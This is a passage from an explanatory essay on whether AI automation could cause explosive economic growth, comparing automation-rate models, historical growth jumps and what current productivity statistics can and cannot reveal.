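The two models give very different timings partly because they assume very different rates of automation. Jones and Tonetti's projections for the whole economy start with machines taking over about 2% to 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. For AI research, Tadepalli estimated about 60% every 131 days. Explosive growth is decades away at the earliest if the economy follows the first pattern, but it could arrive much sooner if the second spreads beyond software.

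Nobody has measured which is more likely. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating whether acceleration could sustain itself once economic feedback is included to future work.

### Past jumps in world growth

The growth of the whole world economy has sped up before, though over much longer than six years. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided history into periods with roughly steady growth rates. He estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began farming, and every 15 years after they industrialized. Growth became about 280 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. A similar jump today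 would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

No single producer captured these gains. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain, where industrialisation began, had only about 9% of world output in 1870. The gains spread widely but unevenly. By his figures, China's share fell from about a third in 1820 to around 5% in 1950, mainly because other countries had industrialised first.

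Hanson's estimates are uncertain because nobody measured world output for most of the period. Researchers estimate it by multiplying rough population figures by guesses about income, and published estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argues that the early data are too poor to distinguish a few separate jumps from one long, gradual acceleration. Hanson also lists only two jumps, too few to predict when another will come or how large it will be.

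Kremer proposed in a second 1993 paper that growth accelerated gradually because a larger population has more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports a larger population. This feedback broke down when richer families began having fewer children, and world population growth has slowed since the late 1960s. If AI could do the work of people, output could once again produce more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* favours this kind of model, partly because it fits both the acceleration of the distant past and the steady growth of recent times.

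US growth over the last 150 years is evidence against expecting any one technology to make growth jump. Jones raises the possibility that electricity and computers only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same, much as better tools only kept Moore's law going.

### What national statistics can show so far

In May 2026, Jones said that automation had not sped up American growth, which has stayed at about 2% a year.

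This counts against one version of Jones and Tonetti's second projection. If every industry had already begun to improve like the computer industry, income per person should be growing by about 4% a year, and output per hour by about the same unless people were working much more. But the change could start later than the projection assumes. The figure fits their first projection well, but it would fit a future without AI just as well. In that projection, growth rises by half a percentage point in about 50 years, while actual productivity growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next. Davidson and colleagues' simulation has not been tested, because AI does not yet do all software research.

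A real effect of AI could easily go unnoticed in growth figures. By Hulten's theorem, if AI raised productivity by 50% in a sector with sales equal to 2% of GDP, total output would rise by about 0.8%. Spread over two years, that adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, well within the usual variation. Businesses may also spend time reorganising before they produce more, as factory owners did with electric motors. Output per hour can also overstate gains in efficiency, because more data centres and machines can raise it for a while even if businesses use them no more efficiently than before.

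A few years of faster growth would not show which model is right either. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the computer boom from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, then slowed again. Figures for individual sectors could be more useful. Rapid productivity gains in software would fit every model here, but similar gains in construction and elderly care would mean that automation had begun to reach tasks that people still do in the slow projections.
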